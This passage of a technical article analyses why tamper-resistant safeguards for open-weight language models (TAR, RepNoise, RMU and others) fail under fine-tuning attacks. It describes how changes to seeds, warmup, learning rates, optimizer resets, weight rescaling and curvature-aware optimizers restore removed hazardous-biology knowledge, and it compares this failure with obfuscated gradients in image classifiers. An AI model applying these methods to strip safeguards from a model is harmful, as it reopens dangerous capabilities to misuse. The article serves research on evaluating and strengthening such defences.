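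Longer simulated attacks helped as well. Tamirisa and colleagues varied their length from 8 to 64 steps, and found that longer ones tended to make the loss of a later 1,000-step attacker plateau at a higher level and for more steps. On the version trained with 64 steps, the attacker's loss stopped falling after about 200 steps and never went below 7, which means that the model gave the correct next token a typical probability of at most about one in 1,100. This is good evidence that TAR can withstand attacks longer than those it was trained on, but poor evidence that it removes the capability, because a run that has diverged or stalled also produces a long plateau, and this attacker used one of the two learning rates that the defender had simulated.

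### Badly scaled and flat regions

Steepness in every direction costs an attacker little, since a smaller learning rate compensates for it completely. A mixture of steep and flat directions is a more serious obstacle. Take two weights with

$$L = \tfrac12\left(\theta_1^2 + 10{,}000\,\theta_2^2\right)$$

The condition number is 10,000. The steep direction limits the learning rate to less than 2/10,000. At a rate of 1/10,000, one step removes the whole error in $\theta_2$, but the error in $\theta_1$ shrinks by only one part in 10,000 per step and takes about 46,000 steps to fall to 1%. The best fixed rate, just under the limit, still needs about 23,000 steps. Someone who tested this model with 500 or 5,000 steps at many rates would find that every run either diverged or left much of the error in $\theta_1$.

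The delay comes from the units we measure the weights in. If we write $\phi = 100\,\theta_2$, the loss becomes $\tfrac12(\theta_1^2 + \phi^2)$. Both curvatures are now 1, so gradient descent with a learning rate of 1 reaches the minimum in one step. In the original units, this is the same as dividing the gradient for $\theta_2$ by 10,000 before each step.

Rosati and colleagues prove a general version for real networks, in their paper on information content. Let $A$ be an invertible matrix that rescales the weights without changing the loss. Gradient descent that starts from the rescaled weights $A\theta$ then follows the same path, translated back into the original units, as

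$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\, P\, \nabla L(\theta_t), \qquad P = A^{-1}A^{-\top}$$

If a defender multiplies the query weights by 10 and divides the key weights by 10, $P$ divides the query gradients by 100 and multiplies the key gradients by 100. This changes how fast the two sets of weights train relative to each other by a factor of 10,000, but leaves every output the same. An attacker who recognises the mismatch can undo it with one multiplication. The formula holds for plain gradient descent when the attacker trains all the weights involved, and other optimizers need their own analysis.

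Momentum, which lets each step build on earlier ones, also reduces the delay, even if the attacker doesn't know about the mismatch. Nesterov's accelerated method is a form of gradient descent with momentum, and the bounds that Rosati, Zeng and colleagues use for it grow with the square root of the largest curvature. In the two-weight example, the method cuts the number of steps from tens of thousands to a few hundred.

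Flat regions cause the opposite problem by slowing training. In the earlier example, setting $s = 1/10$ reduces the curvature to a hundredth of its value at $s = 1$, and a learning rate 100 times larger cancels the slowdown. With the loss $\tfrac12\lambda\theta^2$, the same drop in curvature raises the number of steps the attacker needs at a learning rate of 0.1 from 44 to about 4,600, but it also raises the limit on the rate from 2 to 200, so the attacker can use the larger rate. The attacker can also keep the old rate and train for longer. For this reason, Rosati and colleagues don't expect simple flattening to work as a defence.

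A larger learning rate does not help at an exactly flat point, because the gradient there is zero. In an example from Rosati and colleagues' paper on information content, a model outputs $a\,b\,x$, and the attacker wants the output to equal $x$, which is always 1 or −1. At $(a,b) = (0,1)$ the output is zero, and one step of size 1 reaches the target. At $(0,0)$ the output is also zero, but so is the gradient for both weights, so gradient descent never changes them. This is an obstacle only for an attacker who starts exactly there. If the attacker first nudges both weights to 0.01, gradient descent at a rate of 0.1 removes 99% of the loss in about 60 steps, most of which are needed to get away from the flat point.

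### Why Adam complicates the picture

Adam's steps don't depend on the gradient in the way these examples assume. In symbols, each weight moves by

$$\eta\,\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v}}$$

where $\hat m$ and $\hat v$ are the running averages of the gradients and of their squares, corrected for the fact that they start empty. After the first gradient $g$, they are $g$ and $g^2$, so the first step has size $\eta$ whatever $g$ is.

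In the one-weight example, raising the curvature from 1 to 40 multiplies every gradient by 40, but Adam divides that factor out. The attack follows the same path as before, so the defence that made gradient descent diverge has no effect. Flattening the loss fails for the same reason, unless the gradients become as small as the constant that Adam adds to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Qi and colleagues recorded very large gradients at the start of attacks on TAR and suspect that they cause oversized updates. That can't be the full explanation for AdamW's first step, which is the same size whether the gradients are large or small.

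Adam can still overshoot, because it moves every weight by about the learning rate, even a weight that was almost right. If $\theta$ is 0.01 and the learning rate is 0.1, the first step takes $\theta$ to −0.09 and multiplies the loss by 81, whatever the curvature. In a model with eight billion weights, a first step at a learning rate of 0.00002 barely moves each weight, but the total displacement has a length of about 1.8. If enough of these moves add up along a steep direction, the loss jumps.

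The relevant curvature for Adam is therefore the curvature after Adam rescales the weights. Kalra and Barkeshli call its largest value the preconditioned sharpness. According to *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability* (2022), the limit at learning rate $\eta$ is $38/\eta$ with Adam's usual momentum setting of 0.9, for a version of Adam that keeps its rescaling fixed and computes each gradient on the whole dataset. In two of Kalra and Barkeshli's small networks, the preconditioned sharpness began at roughly 100,000 and 1,000,000, because some of the first gradients were close to zero and Adam divides by their size. The learning rates were 0.003 and 0.001, so the limits were about 12,700 and 38,000. Both undefended networks would start far above the limit if training began at the full learning rate.

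This helps explain why practitioners use warmup with Adam. It also bears on the incentive argument, because all of TAR's simulated biology attacks used AdamW without warmup, and TAR creates a new optimizer with empty averages for every round. Every round therefore exposed the defender to the most fragile steps of the attacker's run. However, Kalra and Barkeshli trained from random weights, and a pre-trained model may start in a region where training is more stable.

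Adam's memory creates a further way to stall. Suppose that a weight's first gradient is 1,000 and that all later ones are 1. The average of the squares keeps 99.9% of its value at each step, so it forgets the 1,000 very slowly. At step 100 its corrected value is

$$\hat v = \frac{0.001 \times 0.999^{99} \times 1{,}000^2 + (1 - 0.999^{99})}{1 - 0.999^{100}} \approx 9{,}514$$

and its square root is about 97.5. The average of the gradients themselves keeps only 90% of its value per step, so by now it is back to about 1. The update is $1/97$ of the learning rate, when it should be the full learning rate. The table continues the calculation.

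| Step | How many times too small the update is |
|---|---|
| 100 | 97 |
| 500 | 39 |
| 1,000 | 24 |
| 2,000 | 13 |
| 5,000 | 2.8 |

Over the first 1,000 steps, the weight travels about 3% as far as it would have without the large gradient. At step 64, where TAR's simulated attacks end, the update is still about 109 times smaller than it would otherwise be. A defence that causes one enormous gradient at the start can therefore stall an entire simulated attack, and most of a much longer real one, without removing the capability. If the attacker clears the optimizer state right after the first step, the averages restart from gradients of 1 and the next update is full size.

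The same thing happens in ordinary training. In *SPAM*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) observed gradient spikes up to 1,000 times the normal size while training language models of up to a billion parameters. They simulated a spike of 10 among gradients that averaged 0.1. The running average of the gradients recovered after about 50 steps, but the running average of their squares was still affected after more than 200. In Kalra and Barkeshli's networks, the gradients shrank again within a few steps of an early spike, but the lingering average of the squares kept Adam's updates small for a long time, and training had difficulty leaving the high-loss region.

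### Which change of settings helps against which obstacle

The changes that attackers make to a fine-tuning run are standard tools for difficult training, and each works on a particular obstacle.

| Obstacle | What helps | Why | Limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The loss is too steep for the learning rate | Smaller learning rate | Brings the step below the stability limit | Progress in flat directions slows down |
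| The loss is steep only near the released weights | Warmup | Keeps the steps small until the weights have left the steep region | Fails if the loss stays steep |
| A few gradients are enormous | Clipping, which caps their size | Keeps them out of the update and the running averages | Doesn't shorten Adam's first step |
| An old spike still inflates Adam's averages | Clearing the optimizer state | Later steps depend on recent gradients only | Doesn't repair weights that have already moved |
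| Steep and flat directions occur together | Rescaling the weights, or a curvature-aware optimizer | Gives each direction a suitable step | Optimizers only estimate the curvature |
| The loss is flat everywhere | Larger learning rate or more steps | Makes up for the small gradients | Cannot move weights whose gradient is exactly zero |

Lowering the learning rate is the simplest change, and finding a suitable rate can take little compute. For most of their networks, Kalra and Barkeshli could estimate the highest stable starting rate from about ten evaluations of the loss. However, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues note that many language models fail to learn at all below a learning rate of about 0.000001. Their defence aims to raise curvature enough to push the stability limit below that rate, which would leave the attacker with no workable rate for an ordinary optimizer.

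Warmup is useful because high curvature near the start of a run can be temporary. Kalra and Barkeshli compared many combinations of warmup length and final learning rate, and found that by far the largest benefit of warmup is that it lets a network tolerate higher rates. With Adam, the preconditioned sharpness starts high and falls by itself over the early steps, so a slow start avoids loss spikes. In the one-weight example, if the curvature were 40 near the released weights and 1 further away, the highest stable rate would rise from 0.05 to 2. An attacker with a fixed rate of 0.1 would diverge at once, but one who started at 0.01 could leave the steep region and then train at 0.1. Kalra and Barkeshli's experiments, all on fairly small networks, don't show whether the loss around a defended model flattens like this, so that would need to be tested.

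A curvature-aware optimizer does more than Adam because Adam rescales each weight separately. In the two-weight example, each direction corresponds to a single weight, so Adam's rescaling removes the mismatch. If the loss surface is rotated by 45 degrees, the loss is steep when both weights rise together and flat when one rises as the other falls. Each weight then has a curvature of about 5,000, so Adam scales both alike and the condition number remains 10,000.

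The optimizers Sophia and AdaHessian estimate curvature during training, but they also do so for each weight separately, so in principle they have the same limitation. Muon instead adjusts the update to a whole weight matrix so that no direction dominates, which lets it correct some mismatches that involve many weights at once. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues tested all three and report that curvature-aware optimizers very easily undid earlier defences, but not their own defence, which deliberately makes the curvature extreme.

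The evidence for clipping and resets comes from ordinary training. Huang and colleagues built both into an optimizer called SPAM. It clears Adam's averages at regular intervals and follows each reset with 150 steps of warmup, because the first steps after a reset are as fragile as those at the start of training. Between resets, it shrinks any gradient that is far larger than the running average for its weight. That comparison relies on earlier gradients, so it can't protect against a spike on the first step, where a defence would be most likely to put one. A fixed cap on the gradients doesn't rely on earlier ones. SPAM outperformed Adam in Huang and colleagues' pre-training and fine-tuning experiments, but none of their models was defended. Nobody seems to have published a test of optimizer resets on a defended model, so it is only a prediction that clearing Adam's averages would let a stalled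 attack make progress again.

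## The evidence from TAR and similar defences

Independent tests suggest that TAR resists particular optimizers rather than removing the capability. Two research groups recovered most of the lost WMDP-Bio score by changing the order of the training data, the schedule or the learning rate, with little or no extra compute. TAR still delays recovery by a factor of roughly three to seven. The groups disagree about why the unsuccessful attacks fail.

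### The original claim and its revision

In their August 2024 preprint, Tamirisa and colleagues claimed that attackers could not remove TAR's safeguards "even after thousands of steps of fine-tuning". They tested the biology version against 28 attacks. Most ran for 1,000 steps, and two ran for 5,000 steps on biology text that TAR's training had not used. The two attacks that used LoRA succeeded. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledged that TAR does not resist such attacks and predicted that later work could easily fix this.

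All of TAR's simulated attacks changed every weight directly. LoRA instead trains two thin matrices, one of which starts at zero, so its first step changes the model less. With the preprint's settings and the usual random starting values, that step changes a typical weight in a large matrix by less than a tenth of the learning rate, while full fine-tuning with Adam changes it by the whole learning rate. If TAR depends on large changes at the start of training, this could be why LoRA gets past it, but Tamirisa and colleagues did not test that explanation.

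Some of the other attacks were probably weak. Tamirisa and colleagues varied the optimizer but kept the learning rate between 0.000002 and 0.00004, a normal range for AdamW. Two of the other optimizers, Adadelta and gradient descent with momentum, usually need much higher rates, so their failure would be weak evidence that the defence works.

Tamirisa and colleagues narrowed their claim in the version published at ICLR in 2025. They now describe resistance to 26 attacks and to "hundreds of steps", with 500 steps as the default. In the acknowledgements, they thank five of the researchers who had meanwhile re-tested TAR. They ran each attack with three random seeds and reported the averages. In the biology tests, 18 of the 26 attacks left the WMDP-Bio score between 24% and 30%. Two raised it to 43% and 44%, and six raised it to between 52% and 68%, compared with 70.5% for the undefended model.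 The middle scores are hard to interpret, because an average of 43% could come from three similar runs or from one run at 70% and two near 30%.

Tamirisa and colleagues write that TAR's robustness varies against LoRA-style attacks and against some learning rates outside the simulated set, and they conclude that TAR is sensitive to which attacks the defender simulates. They come close to conceding that the resistance is optimizer-specific, although they present the sensitivity as a gap that more training could close. The version of TAR that protects refusals had a much smaller effect. After fine-tuning attacks, harmful prompts succeeded 63.9% of the time on the TAR model and 72.5% on an ordinary refusal-trained one.

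### The same attack with a different random seed

Qi and colleagues tested the models that TAR's designers had released. Two of these are for biology. The designers had accidentally included a lot of biology text in the harmless data for the first, and they released a second without it. Most of the re-tests use the second model.

Qi and colleagues took three attacks from Tamirisa and colleagues' evaluation of TAR and ran each one five times with the original code and settings, changing only the order of the training data. The original code was meant to shuffle the data, but part of it could silently restore a fixed order, so Qi and colleagues shuffled the data beforehand. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third reached about 45% on WMDP-Bio. Those scores fell within the range of the new runs, but the best of the five runs for each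 attack exceeded 60%, close to the undefended model's score.

This result is hard to explain if the knowledge was missing. The successful and unsuccessful runs used the same roughly 6,000 texts for the same number of steps. A model that had to learn the subject from those texts should learn about as much whatever their order, whereas the outcome of unstable training often depends on which examples come first. The best scores are also well above the 46% that a model could get by always choosing the longest answer. The attacks trained on biology text, so they could have taught the model some of what it needed, but training on TAR's harmless data alone also restored much of the score.

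The first released model scored higher on WMDP-Bio when it was tested differently, even without fine-tuning. It scored about 25% in the standard format, which compares the probabilities of the letters A to D, but above 45% when Qi and colleagues put the questions in Llama 3's chat format and had graders read the full answers. Just adding the marker that normally opens a text raised the standard score from 24.0% to 39.8%. This is reasonable evidence that the first model still had some of the knowledge, though always choosing the longest answer would also score about 45%. The second model stayed between 24% and 28% in the formats they tried with letter probabilities, and reading its full answers made no difference either, so any evidence that it kept the knowledge has to come from fine-tuning.

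RepNoise, which pushes the activations from harmful text towards noise, was just as sensitive to the seed. Its designers had tested it at three learning rates with a fixed data order, so each attack gave the same result every time. Qi and colleagues turned on shuffling and ran each attack five times. At the two higher rates, the most harmful of the five models was about as harmful as an undefended Llama 2 chat model after the same attack. An attacker could therefore break the defence by repeating a failed run a few times. RepNoise's designers had reported success at these rates, although they had acknowledged that high learning rates could defeat it.

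The choice of training software also mattered. Qi and colleagues repeated the attacks with a widely used trainer from Hugging Face instead of the custom training code that came with each defence. Against RepNoise, the attacks became more consistent and left the defended model as harmful as the undefended one. Against TAR, they became more stable and usually more successful.

Qi and colleagues found an error in the original code that may explain part of the RepNoise result. The code trained the model to predict every token, including the user's question and the padding added to short examples, while Qi and colleagues trained it only on the answers. They also found that 75.3% of the test questions appeared in the attacker's training data. When they repeated the comparison with separate data, the defended and undefended models were again about equally harmful, so the overlap doesn't explain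 why the defence failed.

For TAR, both versions trained on all tokens except padding, so some other difference must be responsible. One possible cause is gradient clipping, which Hugging Face's trainer applies by default and which would limit unusually large gradients. Qi and colleagues don't report testing clipping separately.

### The loss spike at the start of training

Qi and colleagues plotted the loss and the size of the gradient during attacks that often failed against TAR. The gradients were very large in the first few steps, and the loss jumped at the same time. They suspected that oversized updates were breaking the model and predicted that a gentler start would prevent them.

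They tested the prediction by changing only the learning-rate schedule. The original attack raised the rate over 30 steps and then kept it constant. The new one raised it to the same maximum over 100 steps and then gradually lowered it. The spike largely disappeared, the loss fell smoothly towards zero, and the WMDP-Bio score largely recovered in every run. Both attacks took 1,000 steps and about $8.8 \times 10^{17}$ arithmetic operations, so the recovery did not come from extra compute. The new attack counts as a nearby attack under the definition of optimizer-specific resistance, and it succeeded where the developer's version often failed.

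The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the longer warmup and how much from the decaying rate, because Qi and colleagues changed both at once. The warmup must have removed the initial spike, since the rate only begins to fall after step 100. The decay may have helped later in the run.

The fall in loss is weaker evidence than the rise in the test score. With 64 examples per step, 1,000 steps go through the 6,046 training texts more than ten times, so a model can reach a very low loss by memorising them, even if it can't answer questions about biology. A recovery after 1,000 steps contradicts the preprint's claim, but not necessarily the conference version's claim about hundreds of steps, which needs to be tested with shorter attacks.

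### Damage to general ability

TAR's designers measured general ability mainly with the multiple-choice test MMLU. Qi and colleagues also tested tasks that require the model to write something, and found far more damage. The table gives their scores for the original Llama 3 model and the second TAR model, using the better of two prompt formats for each test. Scores are percentages except the last, which is a grade out of 10.

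| Test | What it measures | No defence | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | General knowledge, multiple choice | 65.7 | 55.0 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics problems | 74.4 | 4.8 |
| MATH | Harder mathematics problems | 20.4 | 4.2 |
| BBH | Difficult reasoning tasks | 56.1 | 24.9 |
| HumanEval | Writing short programs | 54.7 | 21.1 |
| TruthfulQA | Truthful and informative answers | 44.2 | 31.6 |
| MT-Bench | Conversation, graded out of 10 | 6.8 | 5.3 |

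On GSM8K the model often wrote strings of unrelated words in several languages. It did the same when asked harmless biology questions such as "What is microbiology?" To measure how natural the answers looked, Qi and colleagues wrote 100 such questions and calculated the perplexity of the answers using GPT-2, an older language model. Perplexity is higher when text is harder to predict. The average was 3.8 for the original model, 5.0 for the first TAR model and 16.4 for the second.

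TAR's objective plausibly explains the damage, because it rewards near-random predictions even of the ordinary words in biology text. This disruption may have spread from the attacked model to the unattacked one. Removing biology text from the harmless data would make this worse, because nothing would then train the second model to keep writing normally about biology. The second model lost more harmless biology than the first, but its knowledge was better hidden.

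TAR also weakened existing refusals. The share of harmful requests the model answered rose from 22.2% to 32.2% on one test and from 4.3% to 18.8% on another. TAR's biology version was not designed to protect refusals, but a developer who released it would have to accept this side effect.

### A sweep over learning rates

In their 2026 study of convergence rates, Rosati and colleagues measured how quickly an attacker could recover the ability at different learning rates. They attacked ten existing defences with AdamW, using three seeds at each rate, and counted the steps until the model scored above 60% on WMDP-Bio. The table gives the average number of steps for an undefended model and for models defended with TAR, RepNoise and RMU (the unlearning method that Li and colleagues published with the WMDP benchmark). If a model had not passed 60% after 510 steps, the table gives its final score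 as a percentage instead.

| Learning rate | No defence | TAR | RepNoise | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 93 steps | 30.7% | 46.8% | 55.8% |
| 0.000005 | 30 steps | 126 steps | 40 steps | 40 steps |
| 0.000008 | 20 steps | 76 steps | 30 steps | 33 steps |
| 0.00001 | 20 steps | 66 steps | 30 steps | 30 steps |
| 0.00003 | 10 steps | 66 steps | 33 steps | 23 steps |

At the lowest learning rate, TAR looks almost completely successful, because its score rose only from 29.0% to 30.7%. At every other rate it failed within 126 steps. At least for this attack, that also contradicts the conference version's claim that TAR resists hundreds of steps. Two of the other defences held out longer at some rates. GradDiff, an unlearning method, averaged 223 steps at 0.000005. A model that O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered text was still below the threshold after 510 steps at 0.00001, but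 exceeded it after 126 steps at 0.00003. Rosati and colleagues conclude that none of the earlier methods withstands ordinary fine-tuning once the learning rate varies.

These scores are not comparable with those from the earlier tests. The undefended model starts at 48.2% here, whereas Tamirisa and colleagues measured 70.5% for the closely related Llama 3 model. Even an undefended model therefore needs some training to pass 60%, so the useful comparison is between the columns.

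From the second row down, TAR took 4.2, 3.8, 3.3 and 6.6 times as many steps as the undefended model. An attacker who knew the best learning rate for each model would need 66 steps instead of 10. TAR also took two to three times as many steps as RMU, which involves no simulated attacks, so training against simulated attacks did slow the attacker. But the delay is only a few dozen steps. An attacker with enough compute for the 500-step attack in TAR's own threat model could run 66 steps, and could also try several learning rates and seeds.

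The attacks at the lowest learning rate may have been too short rather than stalled. By the crude measure of learning rate times number of steps, TAR recovered at 0.00063 for a rate of 0.000005, 0.00061 for 0.000008 and 0.00066 for 0.00001, while the run at the lowest rate ended at 0.00051. However, its score had barely moved by then, so the recovery would have had to be quite sudden.

For RepNoise, the product at recovery was between 0.0002 and 0.0003 at the three middle rates. At the lowest rate, the product reached about twice that without the run reaching the threshold. This is harder to attribute to a short run, so RepNoise probably does have a region where small steps make poor progress.

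The attack's success against TAR at a learning rate of 0.00003 is surprising because this is between the two rates its designers had simulated, 0.00002 and 0.00004. The three runs took 66 steps on average, with a standard deviation of 25, so at least one must have succeeded in fewer than the 64 steps of a simulated attack. Something besides the learning rate, such as the training text, must help explain why this attack worked when the simulated ones didn't.

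### Is the loss too steep or too flat?

Qi and colleagues' explanation involves a loss that is too steep, or at least gradients that are too large, at the start of training. In an appendix, Rosati and colleagues argue that existing defences mostly rely on flatness rather than steepness. They first examined the singular values of each weight matrix, which describe how strongly the matrix stretches its inputs in different directions. Very large singular values would tend to make the loss steep, but the values in TAR and the other defended models were close to the original model's. These defences therefore don't work by enlarging the weight matrices.

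This doesn't rule out steepness altogether. Curvature also depends on the input text and on how the directions in successive matrices line up. Rosati and colleagues use this alignment to explain how the loss could become flatter without a change in singular values, but it could also make the loss steeper. They analyse the weight matrices and the size of the gradients, but don't measure the Hessian of the defended models.

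In their account, harmful text produces activations in directions that the matrices hardly stretch, so moving the weights has little effect on the harmful loss. Training on other subjects can continue normally. A higher learning rate would help the attacker, but steep directions elsewhere may limit how high it can go. As expected, they saw the gradients become small and the loss stop changing during failed attacks on RepNoise, GradDiff and another unlearning method, NPO. They do not list TAR among the defences that showed this pattern.

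They tested the idea by multiplying the largest singular values in 20 layers of each defended model by 10 and adding matrices that cancelled the effect on the output. Their own defence, SpecDef, makes the same kind of change at much greater strength. If the models were resisting the attacker because their loss was flat, making it steeper in this way should help the attacker.

RepNoise had resisted for all 510 steps, but after the rescaling it passed 60% in 26 steps. RMU failed in 23 steps, and the other unlearning methods failed in between 56 and 196. The result for TAR was less clear. Its runs lasted 70 steps on average, but at least one of the three diverged, and the average final score was only 51%.

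The test doesn't distinguish flatness from a learning rate that is too low. Suppose a weight of 1 is replaced by the product of 10 and 0.1. An Adam step of 0.001 on the second number changes the product by 0.01, which is ten times the effect of the same step on the original weight. Under Adam, the rescaling therefore works much like a higher learning rate for part of the model. The undefended model also trained faster after the rescaling, taking 20 steps instead of 100.

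The results before rescaling closely match those at the lowest learning rate in the sweep. Raising that rate fivefold, without rescaling, had already cut RepNoise's recovery time from more than 510 steps to 40. Because rescaling adds no information about biology, it shows that the earlier failure did not come from missing knowledge, but it is weaker evidence about the shape of the loss.

Optimizers that estimate curvature provide a better test. If a defence works by creating flat directions, an optimizer that takes larger steps in those directions should remove the delay. Rosati and colleagues tried Sophia, AdaHessian and Muon, each at three learning rates. The table gives the average number of steps to 60%, or the final score if the runs did not reach it within 765 steps.

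| Optimizer | Learning rate | No defence | RepNoise | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sophia | 0.000005 | 26 | 40 | 86 |
| Sophia | 0.00001 | 20 | 30 | 93 steps, final score 58%; at least one run diverged |
| Sophia | 0.00002 | 16 | 30 | All runs diverged |
| AdaHessian | 0.000001 | 146 | 65 | All runs diverged |
| AdaHessian | 0.000003 | 60 | 55 | All runs diverged |
| AdaHessian | 0.000005 | 56 | 45 | All runs diverged |
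| Muon | 0.00001 | 52% | 31% | 30% |
| Muon | 0.00002 | 54%; some runs stopped early | 23% | 30% |
| Muon | 0.00005 | 190 | 410 | 29%; at least one run diverged |

The RepNoise results fit the flatness explanation well. With AdaHessian, the defended model recovered at least as fast as the undefended one at every rate. With Sophia, it took less than twice as long.

On TAR, Sophia restored the ability at the lowest of its three learning rates, but took 86 steps, 3.3 times the 26 it needed on the undefended model. TAR slowed AdamW by about the same factor, and AdamW at a well-chosen rate needed fewer steps than Sophia. Every AdaHessian run on TAR diverged, though none did on the undefended model. Rosati and colleagues describe Sophia and AdaHessian as very effective against earlier defences in general, but for TAR this holds only for Sophia, and only at low rates.

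Sophia and AdaHessian both divide each weight's step by an estimate of its curvature, so a very small estimate can produce a huge step, but only Sophia caps the result. The cap may explain their different results. If so, attacks on TAR fail when steps become too large, as Qi and colleagues suspected. But the huge steps could themselves come from flat directions with curvature estimates near zero, so the result is compatible with either explanation.

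Muon's failure is even harder to interpret. Rosati and colleagues see it as further evidence that the loss is not badly scaled, since Muon is good at correcting that problem. But at the two lower learning rates, Muon also failed to bring the undefended model reliably above 60%. Only the highest rate gives a fair comparison, and at least one of the TAR runs diverged at that rate.

Rosati and colleagues also tested whether the defences made the gradients too noisy to be useful. They averaged the gradient over ten times as much text in one experiment and used a batch size of 64 in another. Neither change weakened most of the defences much, so noise is probably not the main cause.

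The two accounts of TAR may describe different parts of the same process. Qi and colleagues looked at the first few steps of attacks whose learning rate rose to 0.00002, while the resistance in the sweep appeared over 510 steps at 0.000001. Both groups found unusually large gradients at the start. If the loss is steep near the released weights and flat further away, an attack could diverge at a higher learning rate and stall at a lower one. The warmup result is consistent with this. With a 30-step warmup to 0.00002, the learning rate had reached about 0.0000033 by the fifth step, and the loss spiked. With a 100-step warmup, it had reached only 0.000001 by then, the rate at which the runs in the sweep made almost no progress but didn't diverge.

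A single early burst of large gradients could also produce both effects without any flat region. The first updates would damage the model at a high learning rate. At a low rate the model would survive, but the burst would inflate Adam's running averages, which could stall training for hundreds of steps and make the loss look flat. Clearing the optimizer state after the first few steps would test this. If a TAR model then recovered at the lowest rate, that would count against the flatness explanation.

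Neither idea explains all the results. Qi and colleagues saw the spike at a learning rate between 0.00001 and 0.00003. At both of those rates, all of Rosati and colleagues' AdamW attacks on TAR succeeded without the perplexity doubling, which was their test for divergence. The two experiments used different training text and software, and possibly different models, since Rosati and colleagues name Llama 3.1 in the sweep and Llama 3 in the appendix. Settling the question would require attacking one TAR model at several learning rates with the same data and code, and measuring the curvature during each attack.

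## The comparison with obfuscated gradients in image classifiers

Defences for image classifiers failed in a similar way several years before TAR. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined defences that had withstood standard gradient-based attacks. Most had only made the gradients useless to those attacks, and the classifiers were still vulnerable to modified ones.

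### The 2018 attacks

An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. If $x$ is the original image and $x'$ the altered one, then

$$D(x, x') \le \epsilon \quad\text{and}\quad c(x') \ne c^*(x)$$

where $D$ measures the change, $\epsilon$ is a small limit, $c$ is the classifier's label and $c^*$ the correct one. A common limit lets each colour value change by at most 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is 8 of 256 brightness levels and too little for a person to notice. An attacker who has the network keeps its weights fixed and adjusts the pixels. Each step moves them in the direction that raises the classifier's loss and cuts back any change that exceeds the limit. Athalye and colleagues used between 100 and 10,000 steps.

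A defence can break this search while the adversarial examples still exist. Athalye and colleagues describe three ways in which this happens.

Shattered gradients are gradients that don't exist or are wrong. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change in the value usually leaves the row unchanged, so the attacker has no gradient to follow. Athalye and colleagues ran the network normally but used a smooth approximation of the encoding to compute the gradient. Accuracy under attack fell from 50% to 0%.

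Stochastic gradients come from randomness in the defence. One defence randomly resized and padded every image before classifying it, so a gradient computed for one resizing was unreliable for the next. Its designers had called attacking the full range of resizings "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over random resizings and reduced accuracy from 32.8% to 0%. Against another randomised defence, averaging ten gradients per step was enough for the attack to succeed.

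In a very long chain of computation, the gradient is a product of many slopes, so it can become enormous (explode) or shrink to almost nothing (vanish). PixelDefend, for example, cleans an image with a generative model before classifying it. Athalye and colleagues approximated the gradient of the cleaning step instead of computing it through the whole chain, and accuracy fell from the claimed 46% to 9%.

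ICLR 2018 had 13 papers on defences, according to a talk by Athalye and colleagues. Athalye and colleagues examined the nine that claimed to withstand an attacker with full access to the network but offered no proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and their new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially, leaving that one with 55% accuracy. The other two did not rely on obfuscated gradients, and the attacks did not reduce their claimed robustness.

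Athalye and colleagues also list five signs that a gradient attack is failing although adversarial examples exist:

- An attack with one step does better than an attack with many.
- An attacker without access to the network does better than one with access.
- An attack that may change the image without limit still fails on some images.
- Random guessing finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack misses.
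- A higher limit on the changes doesn't make the attack more successful.

### The three kinds in the training of weights

A fine-tuning attacker needs gradients for the weights instead of the pixels, but those gradients could fail in the same three ways. Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" only for defences whose design necessarily breaks the gradients. They use the broader term "gradient masking" for earlier defences in which the network learned to break gradient descent during training. By that usage, TAR would be learned gradient masking.

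The evidence is weakest for shattered gradients. TAR and RepNoise change the model's weights but not its architecture, so every operation is as differentiable as before. Only numerical errors, such as overflow, could shatter the gradients.

Stochastic gradients are more plausible because fine-tuning already computes each gradient from a small random batch of text. If the gradients of single examples scatter around the true gradient with standard deviation $\sigma$, the average over a batch of $B$ examples has standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt{B}$. A defence could try to make the gradients of individual harmful texts vary so much that this noise hides the true direction. Averaging over ten times as many examples would cut the noise by a factor of about 3.2, which should help the attacker considerably.

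Yet Rosati and colleagues found that averaging over more examples than the usual batch of 6 did little to weaken most of the defences they tested, although they don't think this fully rules out an effect of noise.

The exception was the model that O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered text. At a learning rate of 0.00001, the usual attack left the model at 47.6% on WMDP-Bio after 510 steps. When the attack used batches of 16 and averaged gradients over ten batches before each update, the model passed 60% in about 200 steps. Rosati and colleagues suggest that filtering might have obfuscated the gradients for harmful training.

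That conclusion is uncertain for two reasons. The first is that the new attack may have used more data. The usual attack processed 3,060 examples, or three passes over 1,020 questions. It is unclear whether a "step" in the new attack means an update or a batch of 16. If it means an update, 200 steps processed 32,000 examples, about ten times as many as the usual attack. If it means a batch, the new attack needed only 20 updates and about as much data as the usual one, which would be much stronger evidence for noise.

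The learning rate offers another explanation. In the learning-rate sweep, a rate of 0.00003 had been enough to bring the same model past 60% without any extra averaging. The rate of 0.00001 was also the lowest at which even its unfiltered counterpart learned effectively. Averaging and a higher rate can have much the same effect under Adam, which divides each step by the typical size of the gradient, noise included. For a weight whose true gradient is $\mu$, the average progress per update is roughly

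$$\eta\,\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{\mu^2 + \sigma^2/B}}$$

Suppose the noise in a batch of 6 is ten times the true gradient. The weight then advances at about 10% of the learning rate. With 160 examples per update, the noise falls to 1.9 times the true gradient and progress rises to 46% of the learning rate. The attacker could get a similar speed-up by multiplying the learning rate by 4.6. This happens in any model with noisy gradients, so the result doesn't show that filtering created an unusual obstacle. In a later experiment by Rosati and colleagues, rescaling the weights nearly closed the gap between the filtered and unfiltered models, which also suggests that the obstacle was step size more than noise.

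The best evidence is for exploding and vanishing gradients. Gradients are large at the start of attacks on TAR and small during failed attacks on RepNoise. The image defence PixelDefend caused the problem by adding a long computation in front of the classifier, whereas TAR and RepNoise add no layers and only change the weights. One of the remedies Athalye and colleagues proposed in 2018 still applies. It is a change of variables that lets the attacker search where the gradients neither explode nor vanish. The rescaling that made RepNoise trainable again works on the same principle, since it expresses the same function in different weights.

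### A layer built to block harmful gradients
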